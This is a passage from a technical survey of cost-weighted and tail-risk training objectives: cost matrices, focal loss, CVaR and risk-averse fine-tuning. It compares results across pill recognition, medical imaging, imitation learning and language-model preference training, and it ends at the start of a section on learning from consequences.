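Multiplying an example's loss by a whole-number weight w(y) is the same as repeating the example w(y) times. The model therefore overestimates the probability of outcomes with larger weights. In an example by Ho and Wookey, a model trained on flips of a fair coin, with heads weighted nine times as heavily as tails, predicts heads with probability 0.9.

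A class weight depends only on the right answer. It cannot express that mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is worse than mistaking it for another cancer. For that, a developer needs a cost matrix c(y, k), which lists the cost of answering k when the truth is y. Resheff and colleagues propose two losses that use one:

- bilinear loss: Σ c(y, k) q(k)
- log-bilinear loss: −Σ c(y, k) log(1 − q(k))

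The bilinear loss is the expected cost of an answer drawn from the model's probabilities. Like the plain-distance penalty in the previous section, it is not a proper scoring rule, because it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the answer with the lowest expected cost. Resheff and colleagues combine it with ordinary log loss, weighting the bilinear loss by α and log loss by 1 − α. The log-bilinear loss is almost the same as the bilinear loss when q(k) is small, but it rises much faster as q(k) approaches 1, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Ho and Wookey's real-world-weight cross-entropy adds a log-bilinear term to a class-weighted log loss.

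Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, often appears alongside these methods. Its formula is

−(1 − q(y))^γ log q(y).

With γ = 2 in the focal loss, an example that the model already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps only 1% of its cross-entropy loss, while one at 0.1 keeps 81%. Training therefore concentrates on hard examples, even when errors on them are trivial and errors on easy examples are critical, because the formula has no term for the cost of an error.

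### How the gradient changes

Suppose the right command deletes a folder of temporary files, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The model gives 0.05 to listing the folder, a mistake with a cost of 1, and 0.05 to wiping the disk, a mistake with a cost of 100. The table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to each command's raw score. Training raises scores with negative gradients and lowers scores with positive gradients.

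| Loss | Delete temporary files (right) | List folder (cost 1) | Wipe disk (cost 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log loss with a class weight of 10 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | −0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bilinear loss | −4.55 | −0.20 | 4.75 |
| Real-world-weight cross-entropy, class weight 1 | −4.88 | −0.16 | 5.05 |

The class weight and focal loss change the size of the update but treat the two mistakes alike. Only the losses with a cost matrix push the score for the disk wipe down harder. They even slightly raise the score for listing the folder, because its cost of 1 is lower than the model's current average cost of 5.05.

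For the bilinear loss, the gradient for answer k is its probability q(k) times the difference between its cost and the model's average cost, so the gradient can be large even when q(k) is tiny. If the model gives a probability of one in a million to an answer that costs $1,000,000, the gradient is about 1, compared with a millionth under log loss.

### Training on the quality of decisions

Decision-focused learning includes the decision rule itself in training. The model predicts q, the rule picks the action a(q) with the lowest expected cost, and the loss is the avoidable cost of that action once the truth y is known:

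c(a(q), y) − min c(a, y),

where the minimum is over all available actions. Take the pneumonia example, with a missed case 99 times as costly as a false alarm and so a threshold of 1%. A sick patient to whom the model gives a 0.5% chance of pneumonia adds 99 to the loss. At 2% the patient adds nothing, and the same is true at 60%, since the doctor raises the alarm either way. The loss rewards accuracy only where it changes what the doctor does.

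This method applies the capacity argument more directly than any fixed weight does. But the loss is flat except where the decision changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and developers have to train on a smoother substitute. The method also ties the model to one set of costs, and the model may be inaccurate near the threshold that a different set implies.

### Experiments with digits, pills, skin lesions and air traffic control

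On small problems, cost matrices shift errors away from the kinds designers most want to avoid. Ho and Wookey trained 90 small networks to read handwritten digits. Each network's loss weighted a different confusion, such as reading a 1 as a 2, at 20 times the rest. The average number of these heavily weighted errors fell from 6.67 to 2.57, while the overall error rate rose only from 3.56% to 3.62%. Resheff and colleagues trained 3,600 networks on digits and small photographs and marked between 10 and 50 of the 90 possible confusions as errors to avoid. The bilinear loss greatly reduced those errors with little change in overall accuracy. When the cost term made up 99% of the loss, however, total errors rose substantially.

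Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, studied pharmacies that check dispensed pills by camera. Their dataset has 13,955 images of 20 products. A pharmacist gave four dangerous confusions a cost of 8 or 10, and every other error had a cost of 1. One of the four is between trazodone, a sleep medicine, and glipizide, which lowers blood sugar and can cause seizures in someone who doesn't need it.

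Their method creates new training examples near the boundaries between pills that are dangerous to confuse. Given an image of one pill, the algorithm looks for a small change to the pixels that makes the network more likely to see the dangerous alternative. It stops when the network gives the wrong answer or the change reaches its allowed limit. The network then trains on the altered image with the correct label, which moves the boundary away from the real images. The total cost on the test set fell from 36 to 18, and accuracy stayed at about 99.6%. A penalty based on the cost matrix reduced the cost only to 31, with a standard deviation of 7.8 over five runs.

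Halving the cost meant reducing the number of dangerous errors from three to one, so that comparison rests on very few errors. Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues also tried a smaller network that could not fit the training images as well. It made many more errors, which allows a firmer comparison. Its total cost fell from 434 to 345 with the altered images and to 381 with the penalty.

*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) multiplies the log loss on each medical image by a factor that depends on the network's current prediction. The factor is 20 if the network classifies a cancer as benign, 5 if it classifies benign tissue as cancerous, and 1 otherwise. The table compares this loss with focal loss on three of the paper's four datasets. On the fourth, which consists of brain scans, networks trained with either loss missed almost no tumours.

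| Images and network | Cancers missed, focal loss | Cancers missed, risk-calibrated | Accuracy, focal loss | Accuracy, risk-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.41% | 18.24% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Skin, ViT-B16 | 43.32% | 24.10% | 76.3% | 69.0% |
| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.07% | 6.23% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Prostate, ViT-B16 | 10.69% | 0.81% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 2.95% | 2.36% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
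| Breast, ViT-B16 | 0.89% | 0.59% | 54.8% | 47.8% |

With ResNet-50 on the skin images, missed cancers fell from 121 to 56, while false alarms rose from 176 to 252. That change is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which it surely is. Focal loss gave no protection compared with ordinary log loss, which missed 39.09% of these cancers. Weighting missed cancers more heavily, with factors of 20 and 1, reduced the share missed to 3.58%, but the network then called most lesions malignant.

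Neither this study nor Ho and Wookey's experiment with rare digits includes a comparison with ordinary training followed by a cost-based threshold. Ho and Wookey's error costs imply a threshold of 4.8%, but they tested their ordinary networks at 50%, or at a threshold chosen to maximise a general accuracy score. These experiments therefore show that including costs is better than ignoring them, but not whether the costs belong in the loss.

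Language models can also train on weighted tokens. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to extract instructions from air traffic controllers' radio calls. Forty controllers rated how serious it would be to miss or misread each kind of information. Based on these ratings, the training loss gave extra weight to tokens that state critical details, such as altitudes, runways and call signs. On 500 test calls, the weighted model recovered every action and required detail for 58.4%, compared with 39.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score also improved when all details counted equally, from 0.700 to 0.772, which is surprising if the weighting was meant only to move errors from critical details to minor ones. One possible reason is that ordinary log loss counts every routine formatting token as much as an altitude, so extra weight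 on the content helps in general.

Results on a related task give reason for caution. Models had to judge whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly and, if not, how dangerous the mistake was. Fine-tuning with a weighted loss raised the share of correct danger ratings by Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, from 24.4% to 93.6%. But the share of cases in which it rated the danger too low, the most serious kind of error, also rose from 3.1% to 8.0%.

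*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) describes a coarser method that multiplies the loss on every token in a reply by the same weight, set by the severity of the patient's complaint. At the strongest setting, the highest weight is seven times the lowest.

### Weights that fade during training

The best-known technical objection to loss weights comes from Byrd and Lipton. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks labelled about as many test images "dog" as unweighted networks did. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their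 random starting point.

The effect fades because these networks fit every training example. Call the lead of the right answer's score over its rival the margin, m. When m is large, log loss is approximately e^(−m), so an example with weight w has a loss of

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores. The margins then grow without limit, so the fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of this effect.

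Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues found the same problem with cost matrices. They took a network that had fitted its training digits perfectly and trained it further with a loss that penalised only one chosen confusion. They repeated this for all 90 possible confusions and saw no improvement. If the network makes no mistakes on the training data, a cost matrix has no errors to penalise. The factors in *Risk-Calibrated Learning* have the same limitation, since they exceed 1 only for images that the network currently gets wrong.

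One reply is to change the shape of the loss. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss at a large margin m is roughly 1/m^α. A weight w then divides the margin by w^(1/α) instead of subtracting a constant from it, so the weight still has an effect however large the margins become. In their experiments with neural networks, test accuracy was up to 9% higher with this loss than with weighted log loss.

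Another reply is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary log loss, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183, whereas with weights it was learning all the distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods end in the same place, so the benefit lasts only if training stops in time. Byrd and Lipton also restored some of the effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing. With either method, the effective cost ratio depends on a training setting unrelated to harm. Removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

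The objection is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. People continue the same text in different ways, so a pretrained model cannot reduce its loss to zero, and the weights should keep some influence. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can reach a near-perfect fit, but this takes time. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, the results took more than 100 passes through the data to settle under the more extreme weights, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. However, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

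Catastrophic costs create a different difficulty because they require enormous weights. Suppose a training batch contains 1,000 commands, one of them from a live database session with a weight of 1,000,000. If the model resembles Model A, that one command contributes a gradient of 500,000 to the score of its right answer, while the other 999 together contribute about 10. About 99 batches in 100 contain no live session, so training would have long stretches of ordinary updates and occasional huge jumps. The pill and medical-image studies used much smaller cost ratios, of no more than 20.

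### Why general text has no single cost function

A pharmacist can assign a cost to each possible mix-up among 20 pills. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs of right and wrong tokens, and the cost of each depends on the context. A command that wipes a disk is correct in a manual and harmless in a novel, but it can destroy someone's data in a live session. A wrong prediction in pretraining has no definite cost, because nobody runs the command then and the developer doesn't know who will run it later.

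Developers can still judge the text itself. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gave each sentence or line of code a score R for how acceptable it was, and compared five ways of using the scores with ordinary pretraining:

- Filtering removes documents whose average score is below a threshold.
- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each segment and then uses ordinary log loss. When the model later generates text, it starts from the "good" marker.
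- Unlikelihood training replaces the loss on tokens in bad segments with −log(1 − q), which is the log-bilinear penalty applied to the recorded token.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log loss on each segment by exp(R/β), where β controls how strongly the score matters.
- Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts an estimate of the score to be expected at that point.

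They trained models of 124 million parameters, very small by current standards, on 3.32 billion tokens. Separate experiments aimed to reduce offensive language, personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. Conditional training gave the best balance. It reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and kept most of the models' general ability, although they did worse on a test of whether their code worked. Filtering was also effective but reduced ability more on two of the three tasks. The two methods that weight the loss improved the scores only slightly and reduced ability significantly.

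A likely reason is that exp(R/β) is always positive, so the model still learns to imitate a bad sentence with a low weight, only more slowly. Conditional training lets the model learn from bad text while keeping it separate from good text. It also avoids two of the problems with weights, because the loss remains a proper scoring rule, now for the probability of text given its marker, and there are no weights whose effect can fade.

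*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points to another limit of token weights. A model first predicts each token in a training text and then uses it as context for later predictions. The experiments replaced some words in the training text with wrong ones, then used the exact positions of the errors to try to repair the damage. Giving the wrong words a weight of zero in the loss recovered none of it. Keeping the loss and labelling the wrong words in the model's input recovered about 40%. Even perfectly placed weights may therefore fail, because they change only what the model learns to predict and not what it learns from the context.

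Using the scores early also helped. In the experiment on personal information, conditional training throughout pretraining reduced the average score to 0.0013, while using the scores only for the second half of training reduced it to 0.0018. The models were still far from safe, and after ten rounds an automated search was still finding prompts that provoked worse output. Korbak and colleagues add that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

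### Changing pretraining data for alignment

More recent work mostly changes the training data rather than the loss. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) surveys several such methods, including removing dangerous knowledge and filtering out individual tokens. One system, SafeLM, filters data, rewrites unsafe documents, adds examples of refusals and moral education, and tags harmful content with a special token.

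Filtering out unsafe training data may not be enough to make a model safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can generalise from safe data to unsafe behaviour, and tests this in an artificial medical world with explicit safety rules. One of the methods it compares removes every text with an unsafe outcome. In real-world data, that would also remove the accounts of accidents from which a model could learn how much harm a mistake can do. The paper's own method keeps the same data as ordinary filtering and trains the model to reflect regularly on safety.

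*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the training data in which an AI faces a difficult situation and behaves well or badly. Generating about a billion tokens of these documents cost roughly $500. Models trained on the examples of good behavior behaved better on a range of measures, and those trained on the examples of bad behavior behaved worse. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the difference persisted through post-training.

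These methods change how often a model produces unwanted text or behaviour, but none bases the training signal on how much harm an error would do. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, the privacy score counts pieces of personal information, so an email address counts as much as a social security number. The toxicity score is a classifier's probability that a comment is offensive, which doesn't measure the damage it would do. *Alignment Pretraining* addresses serious misbehaviour by supplying more examples of it, but the loss on each example still doesn't account for the harm an error would do.

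Conditional training could in principle use several markers for different levels of severity instead of one for "bad". Someone would then have to judge how harmful each passage would be if an agent acted on it, and there would still be few passages to label for the rarest situations.

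## The case for optimising the worst outcomes instead of the average

Weights and cost matrices change how heavily each error is penalised, but training still minimises the average penalty, so many good outcomes can offset a terrible one. A tail objective keeps the same penalties but counts only the worst outcomes. A developer can make either change without the other. Minimising the average of a carefully weighted loss protects against the errors the developer has marked as serious, while minimising the tail of plain log loss protects against the model's worst predictions, whether or not they do much harm.

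### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let L be the loss from one run, and let τ be the share of runs that counts as the tail, such as 1%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest value that L exceeds in at most a share τ of runs. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of L over the worst share τ of runs.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 990 each produce a loss of 1, nine a loss of 10 and one a loss of 1,000. The mean loss is 2.08. The worst 1% is ten runs, so CVaR at 1% is (9 × 10 + 1,000)/10 = 109. VaR at 1% is 1, because 99% of the runs have a loss no greater than that. It would still be 1 if the worst loss were a million, whereas CVaR would rise to 100,009.

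During training, the runs that belong to the tail change as the model changes. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 removes the need to identify them first:

CVaR_τ(L) = min over v of { v + (1/τ) E[ max(L − v, 0) ] }.

Here v is a trial threshold, and only the part of a loss above v counts. In the example, v = 1 leaves an average excess of 1.08, which gives 1 + 100 × 1.08 = 109. Thresholds of 0 and 100 give higher totals, 208 and 190. Training can therefore adjust v and the model's parameters together. A run with a loss below v doesn't affect the model's update.

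A tilted loss does something similar without a sharp threshold. It replaces the mean with (1/t) log E[e^(tL)], so each run's influence on training grows exponentially with its loss. The parameter t needs careful setting, because in the example, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the tilted loss from about 2.8 to about 314.

### How much a precaution is worth

If each error is already weighted correctly, the average may be enough. The one disaster in the example contributes 1,000 of the weighted total of 2,080, so it has a large effect on the average. The average suits an operator who makes many runs and can absorb the worst of them, but it is less suitable for one whom a single disaster would ruin, or who suspects that the disaster has been given too little weight.

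Suppose that a precaution costs the same in every run and prevents a disaster that would otherwise occur in fewer than 1% of runs, and that there are no other costs. The precaution is worth the cost of the disaster times its probability if the operator minimises average cost, and 100 times as much if the operator minimises CVaR at τ = 1%, because the CVaR formula divides by τ. The choice of τ therefore determines how much more than the precaution's average value an operator will pay for it.

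When precautions are free, switching from expected cost to CVaR makes less difference than one might expect. For Models A and B from the first section, fewer than 1% of commands cost anything, so CVaR at 1% is exactly 100 times the expected cost, or about $501 for A and $1 for B. The models' ranking and cost ratio stay the same, so the difference between them comes entirely from the cost function. The two objectives disagree only when precautions cost money. Asking a person about every command would cost $5 per command, which is about what A's errors cost on average but only a hundredth of A's CVaR.

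### A worst case over reweighted data

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) also uses an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the highest average loss an adversary could produce by changing how likely each outcome is, if no outcome may become more than 1/τ times as likely as before. When τ is 1%, the adversary can make any run up to 100 times as likely. In the example, it raises the average loss most by putting all the probability on the ten worst runs, which again gives 109.

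Distributionally robust training generalises this idea. The developer chooses a set of distributions close to the data and minimises the average loss under the worst of them. With the set that defines CVaR, any group that makes up at least a share τ of the data has an average loss of at most CVaR_τ, even if nobody has identified the group. If the developer already knows the groups, such as patients from different hospitals, training can minimise the average loss of the worst-off group directly. However, the CVaR guarantee covers very rare groups only if τ is very small. One command in 100,000 came from a session with a live database, so τ would have to be 0.001% or less to cover those sessions.

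### Surprising outcomes and costly ones

None of this says what L should measure. If L is log loss, the tail consists of whatever the model found most surprising.

The CVaR of log loss can favour the safer model by luck. At 1%, it is 0.0106 nats for Model A and 0.0101 for Model B, so it ranks the safer Model B first, which the average failed to do. This happens only because A is unsure in exactly the context where errors are expensive. If sessions in an obscure text editor were just as rare and a wrong command there cost $1, a model that was unsure in the text editor and reliable on live databases would have the same CVaR as a model with the opposite pattern.

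In ordinary text, the tokens with the highest log loss include typing errors, unfamiliar names and the digits of phone numbers. Training a language model on the tail of its log loss would focus on these tokens, although few of them matter and many are impossible to predict. To guard against serious errors, the developer still has to supply a cost function and train on the tail of that cost instead of the log loss.

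### Imitating an expert without the bad runs

Some of the earliest experiments with tail objectives in imitation learning used simulated robots and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's, and the policy learns by trial and error to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

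*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) found that GAIL policies had very bad runs more often than the expert on most of the tasks tested. Its method, risk-averse imitation learning, adds a multiple of the CVaR of a run's total cost to GAIL's objective. The table gives the average reward in the worst 10% of runs on four tasks in which a simulated body must move forward.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
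|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

In a fifth task, reaching for a target, the average cost of the worst runs was 13.3 for GAIL, 9.4 for RAIL and 6.3 for the expert. Relative to the expert's score, RAIL's gains over GAIL ranged from 21.6 to 89 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, so the worst 10% is five runs. The cost RAIL used in training came from the discriminator, so it measured how different a run looked from the expert's, not how much damage it did.

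Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used the same GAIL code in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) but did not find such poor tails. They point out that these simulated robots are deterministic, so the policy's own random choices are the only source of risk. They also corrected an apparent error in a gradient in the RAIL paper. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL, compares the policy's tail with the expert's tail, whereas RAIL compares it with the expert's average behaviour.

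The researchers added noise to make the tasks risky. In one task, the policy balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and some pushes have up to eight times the intended force. The table gives average rewards. The last column covers only the ten best of each method's final 100 policies.

| | All runs | Worst 30% of runs | Worst 30%, ten best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 296 | 109 | 258 |
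| RAIL | 315 | 163 | 229 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | 319 | 208 | 278 |
| Expert | 333 | 294 | 294 |

The three methods are within 8% of each other on average, but risk-sensitive GAIL earns nearly twice as much as GAIL in the worst runs. Much of that advantage disappears in the last column, where GAIL overtakes RAIL. Lacotte and colleagues picked the ten policies by the same measure that they report, which inflates every method's score. Even so, the results suggest a simple alternative to a tail objective, which is to train for the average and then choose among the resulting policies by their worst runs. In another task, swinging up a pendulum, no method came close to the expert.

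They also prove that a policy can imitate the expert closely and still have a different tail of costs. Suppose that the policy's situations and actions differ from the expert's by a distance δ, and that costs change no faster than this distance. The average costs then differ by at most δ, but the CVaRs can differ by δ/τ, which is 100 times as much when τ is 1%.

### Training language models on their worst responses

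Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the language model's average score from the reward model. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that a high average can hide some toxic responses, because good scores offset bad ones.

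In each step of the method, the model responds to a batch of prompts. It learns from all the responses at first, then gradually from only the share with the lowest scores. The tests used GPT-2, a small early language model, which had to complete film reviews in a positive tone or continue internet comments without being toxic. On the most negative film reviews, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary preference training. On the comments most likely to lead to toxic text, the score for avoiding toxicity rose from 1.69 to 2.06. The model became slightly worse at predicting well-written positive reviews, with perplexity rising from 44.3 to 47.4.

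Those scores are averages over the hardest prompts. They show that the model handles hard cases better, but not how bad its rarest responses are.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the worst responses themselves. They trained separate models, each on a different share of its worst responses, and a single model that takes the share as an input. Extra parameters, about 1% of the total, adapt this single model to the chosen share. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards. Higher scores in the table are better.

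| Training | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of responses | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 90% of responses | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable model | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On film reviews, concentrating on the worst responses improved the tail but worsened the broader average, though results varied considerably between training runs. On harmlessness, it improved both. However, the harmlessness score doesn't measure usefulness, so a model could score well by being unhelpful. Stating the desired level of caution in an untrained model's prompt worked much less well.

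Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. Löhr and colleagues criticise this order for medical uses, because averaging can hide a severe error on a few patients among small errors on the rest. Chaudhary and colleagues instead pick the worst responses from the whole batch, so a single dangerous prompt can dominate an update.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also considered helpfulness in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They started from Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while limiting average harm. They replaced the limit on average harm with a constraint on the whole distribution of harm scores, which compares each quantile with the same quantile for a reference model. The quantiles can be weighted differently, and putting all the weight on the worst ones corresponds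 to CVaR.

With CVaR weights, the harm model rated 97% of a 3-billion-parameter model's responses as safe, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF and 55% before either kind of training. The tail of the harm scores improved, but their average got worse, and the reward model rated the responses less helpful. Weights that rise exponentially towards the worst responses, without ignoring the others, did about as well on safety (96%) and matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness. With weights concentrated around a single quantile, which correspond to VaR, only 88% of responses were rated safe.

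Training and scoring used the same harm model. The advantage was smaller on a separate set of adversarial prompts, with another language model as judge. The judge rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. For the version with exponential weights, the figures were 28.0% and 19.9%.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) extends the approach to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In all the experiments described here, though, the tail is a substantial share of responses, and the score comes from a learned model of sentiment, toxicity or harm. The experiments are evidence that training on a tail improves that tail, but they provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a million responses, and none about errors that the scoring model fails to score as serious.

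### Why the probabilities stop being honest

Löhr and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, log loss is no longer a proper scoring rule under a CVaR objective whenever some possible outcomes have losses above the threshold v and others below it.

The proof starts from the true probabilities and changes them slightly. If the change is small enough, the same outcomes stay above the threshold, so only their losses count. The average log loss over those outcomes is lowest for a prediction that assigns all the probability to them. Moving slightly towards that prediction lowers the objective, so the true probabilities cannot be the best report.

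In their example, one outcome has a true probability of 0.8, the other has 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5 nats. If the model reports the true probabilities, the loss on the likely outcome is 0.22, which is below the threshold and so doesn't count. The model can lower its probability for the likely outcome to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, before the loss reaches 0.5. This raises the unlikely outcome's probability to 0.39 and reduces its loss from 1.61 to 0.93. The best report under this objective is therefore about (0.61, 0.39), although the average log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

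With the same threshold, the best report is 0.61 for every true probability above 0.61, so an outcome that is 65% likely gets the same prediction as one that is 99.9% likely. This distortion is worse than the one class weights cause, because anyone who knows a class weight can reverse its effect on the probabilities, but nobody can recover the true probability from a prediction of 0.61. A model trained this way is of little use to someone who wants to apply their own costs later.

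The conflict disappears if the tail objective is used only to make decisions. In their own method, Löhr and colleagues train a network with ordinary log loss and then apply a CVaR rule to its predictions.

### Learning from a few bad runs

Training on the worst 1% of runs leaves only ten to learn from in a batch of 1,000, and their average varies widely between batches. For the agent in the first example, the estimated CVaR is about 9 if the batch contains no disaster, 109 if it contains one and 208 if it contains two. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert runs to train every method, compared with between 1 and 20 in the original GAIL experiments, and describe the need for more samples as an open problem.

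One remedy is to make bad runs more common during training. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces an algorithm, CeSoR, that learns which conditions produce bad runs and samples those conditions more often. This requires at least partial control over the training conditions, which a developer has in a simulator that can produce icy roads on demand but not with a fixed set of recordings. For recordings, a method called AdaCVaR learns which examples have high losses and draws them more often, though it cannot create new rare examples.

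CeSoR also addresses a problem that its paper calls "blindness to success". Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times and succeeds 20 times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The usual update for CVaR uses only the worst runs, and multiplies each one's contribution by the difference between its reward and the threshold. If CVaR covers the worst 10% of runs, those are ten failures with a reward of 0, and the threshold is also 0, so the update is zero. It stays at zero until more than 90 attempts in 100 succeed, so the agent learns nothing from its successes before then.

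Researchers address this by introducing caution gradually. CeSoR starts by learning from all runs and later narrows to the worst ones, and Chaudhary and colleagues adapted their schedule from it. Lacotte and colleagues likewise trained RAIL and the main version of their own method with 100 rounds of ordinary GAIL first. This works if the agent can learn to succeed before it learns to be careful, which is reasonable in a simulator or when the task is writing film reviews, but less attractive where early, careless attempts would do real damage.

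### Too much caution

A policy can improve its worst outcomes by giving up most of its good ones. In the example of 1,000 runs, a policy that cost 100 in every run would have a lower CVaR at 1% than the original, even though its average cost would be 48 times as high. Similarly, a model that gives every outcome the same probability never has a very high log loss. Löhr and colleagues found that such predictions did well on CVaR but badly on average loss in tests on medical images.

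They also studied overcaution in a simulated hospital, where a system decides what to do with each arriving patient. The costs were as follows.

| Patient's condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

A quarter of the septic patients look almost healthy. Another 15% have unusual symptoms, but the training data include only about six of the 120 such patients who would normally appear. Most patients with unusual symptoms in the training data are healthy.

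Training a network on log loss and then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost gave a mean cost of 1.63 per patient and a CVaR of 10.2. Applying a CVaR rule to the same network's probabilities improved the tail, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care and roughly tripled the mean cost.

The paper's own method replaces the single prediction with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. Each patient's set contains every distribution over the three conditions that explains similar patients in the training data nearly as well as the best one does. The fewer similar patients there are, the wider the set. The method then scores each action by its costs above the threshold under the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the action with the lowest score. This reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from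 1.63 to 1.97.

That is much better than sending everyone to intensive care, because the system is cautious mainly with the patients it has the least data on. The advantage shrinks with more data. When the training data included 30 of the unusual septic patients instead of six, the ordinary network's CVaR fell to 7.4 without any tail objective, and a simpler way of constructing the sets did slightly better than the new one.

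### Disasters that are missing from the data

A tail objective can reweight only the losses that appear in the data. In the hospital simulation, Löhr and colleagues varied the number of unusual septic patients in the training data from 120 down to none. SQwash, a method that trains on the highest losses in each batch, avoided the catastrophic decisions as long as the data included some of these patients. With none, it did no better than ordinary training. The credal method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 throughout.

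They obtained a similar result with a simulated driver that plans a route from recorded data. The short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives end in one. The short route still has the higher expected reward, 20.4 compared with 14 for a long, safe detour. A driver that minimises CVaR should take the detour. But if the records contain no crash in the hazardous squares, the estimated chance of a crash there is zero, and the CVaR driver takes the short route, as does a driver that maximises expected reward.

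The credal driver never crashed, however few observations it had. It counts a lack of recorded crashes in a square as evidence of safety only in proportion to the number of recorded passes through it. After k passes without a crash, it treats any crash probability up to 1 − 0.15^(1/k) as plausible. This limit is 85% after one pass, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

This protection depends on having a well-recorded alternative. Each ordinary square had 1,000 recorded passes without a crash, and even then the chance of a crash somewhere on the detour could plausibly have been as high as 4.6%. If the detour had been as poorly recorded as the hazards, the driver would have had no good reason to prefer it. The protection also depends on the designers having listed sepsis and crashes as possible outcomes and assigned them penalties, because a credal set can make up for missing examples of a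 disaster only if someone has listed that disaster.

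## The case for learning from consequences after imitation

A policy can also learn how serious different errors are by acting and observing the consequences. Expert recordings contain few serious mistakes, so a robot trained only on recordings of people carrying glasses has few examples of dropped glasses to learn from. Proponents of this approach use likelihood training to give a policy basic competence, then improve it through reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence comes from robots, though developers also use rewards to train driving systems and language-model agents.

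### How small errors compound

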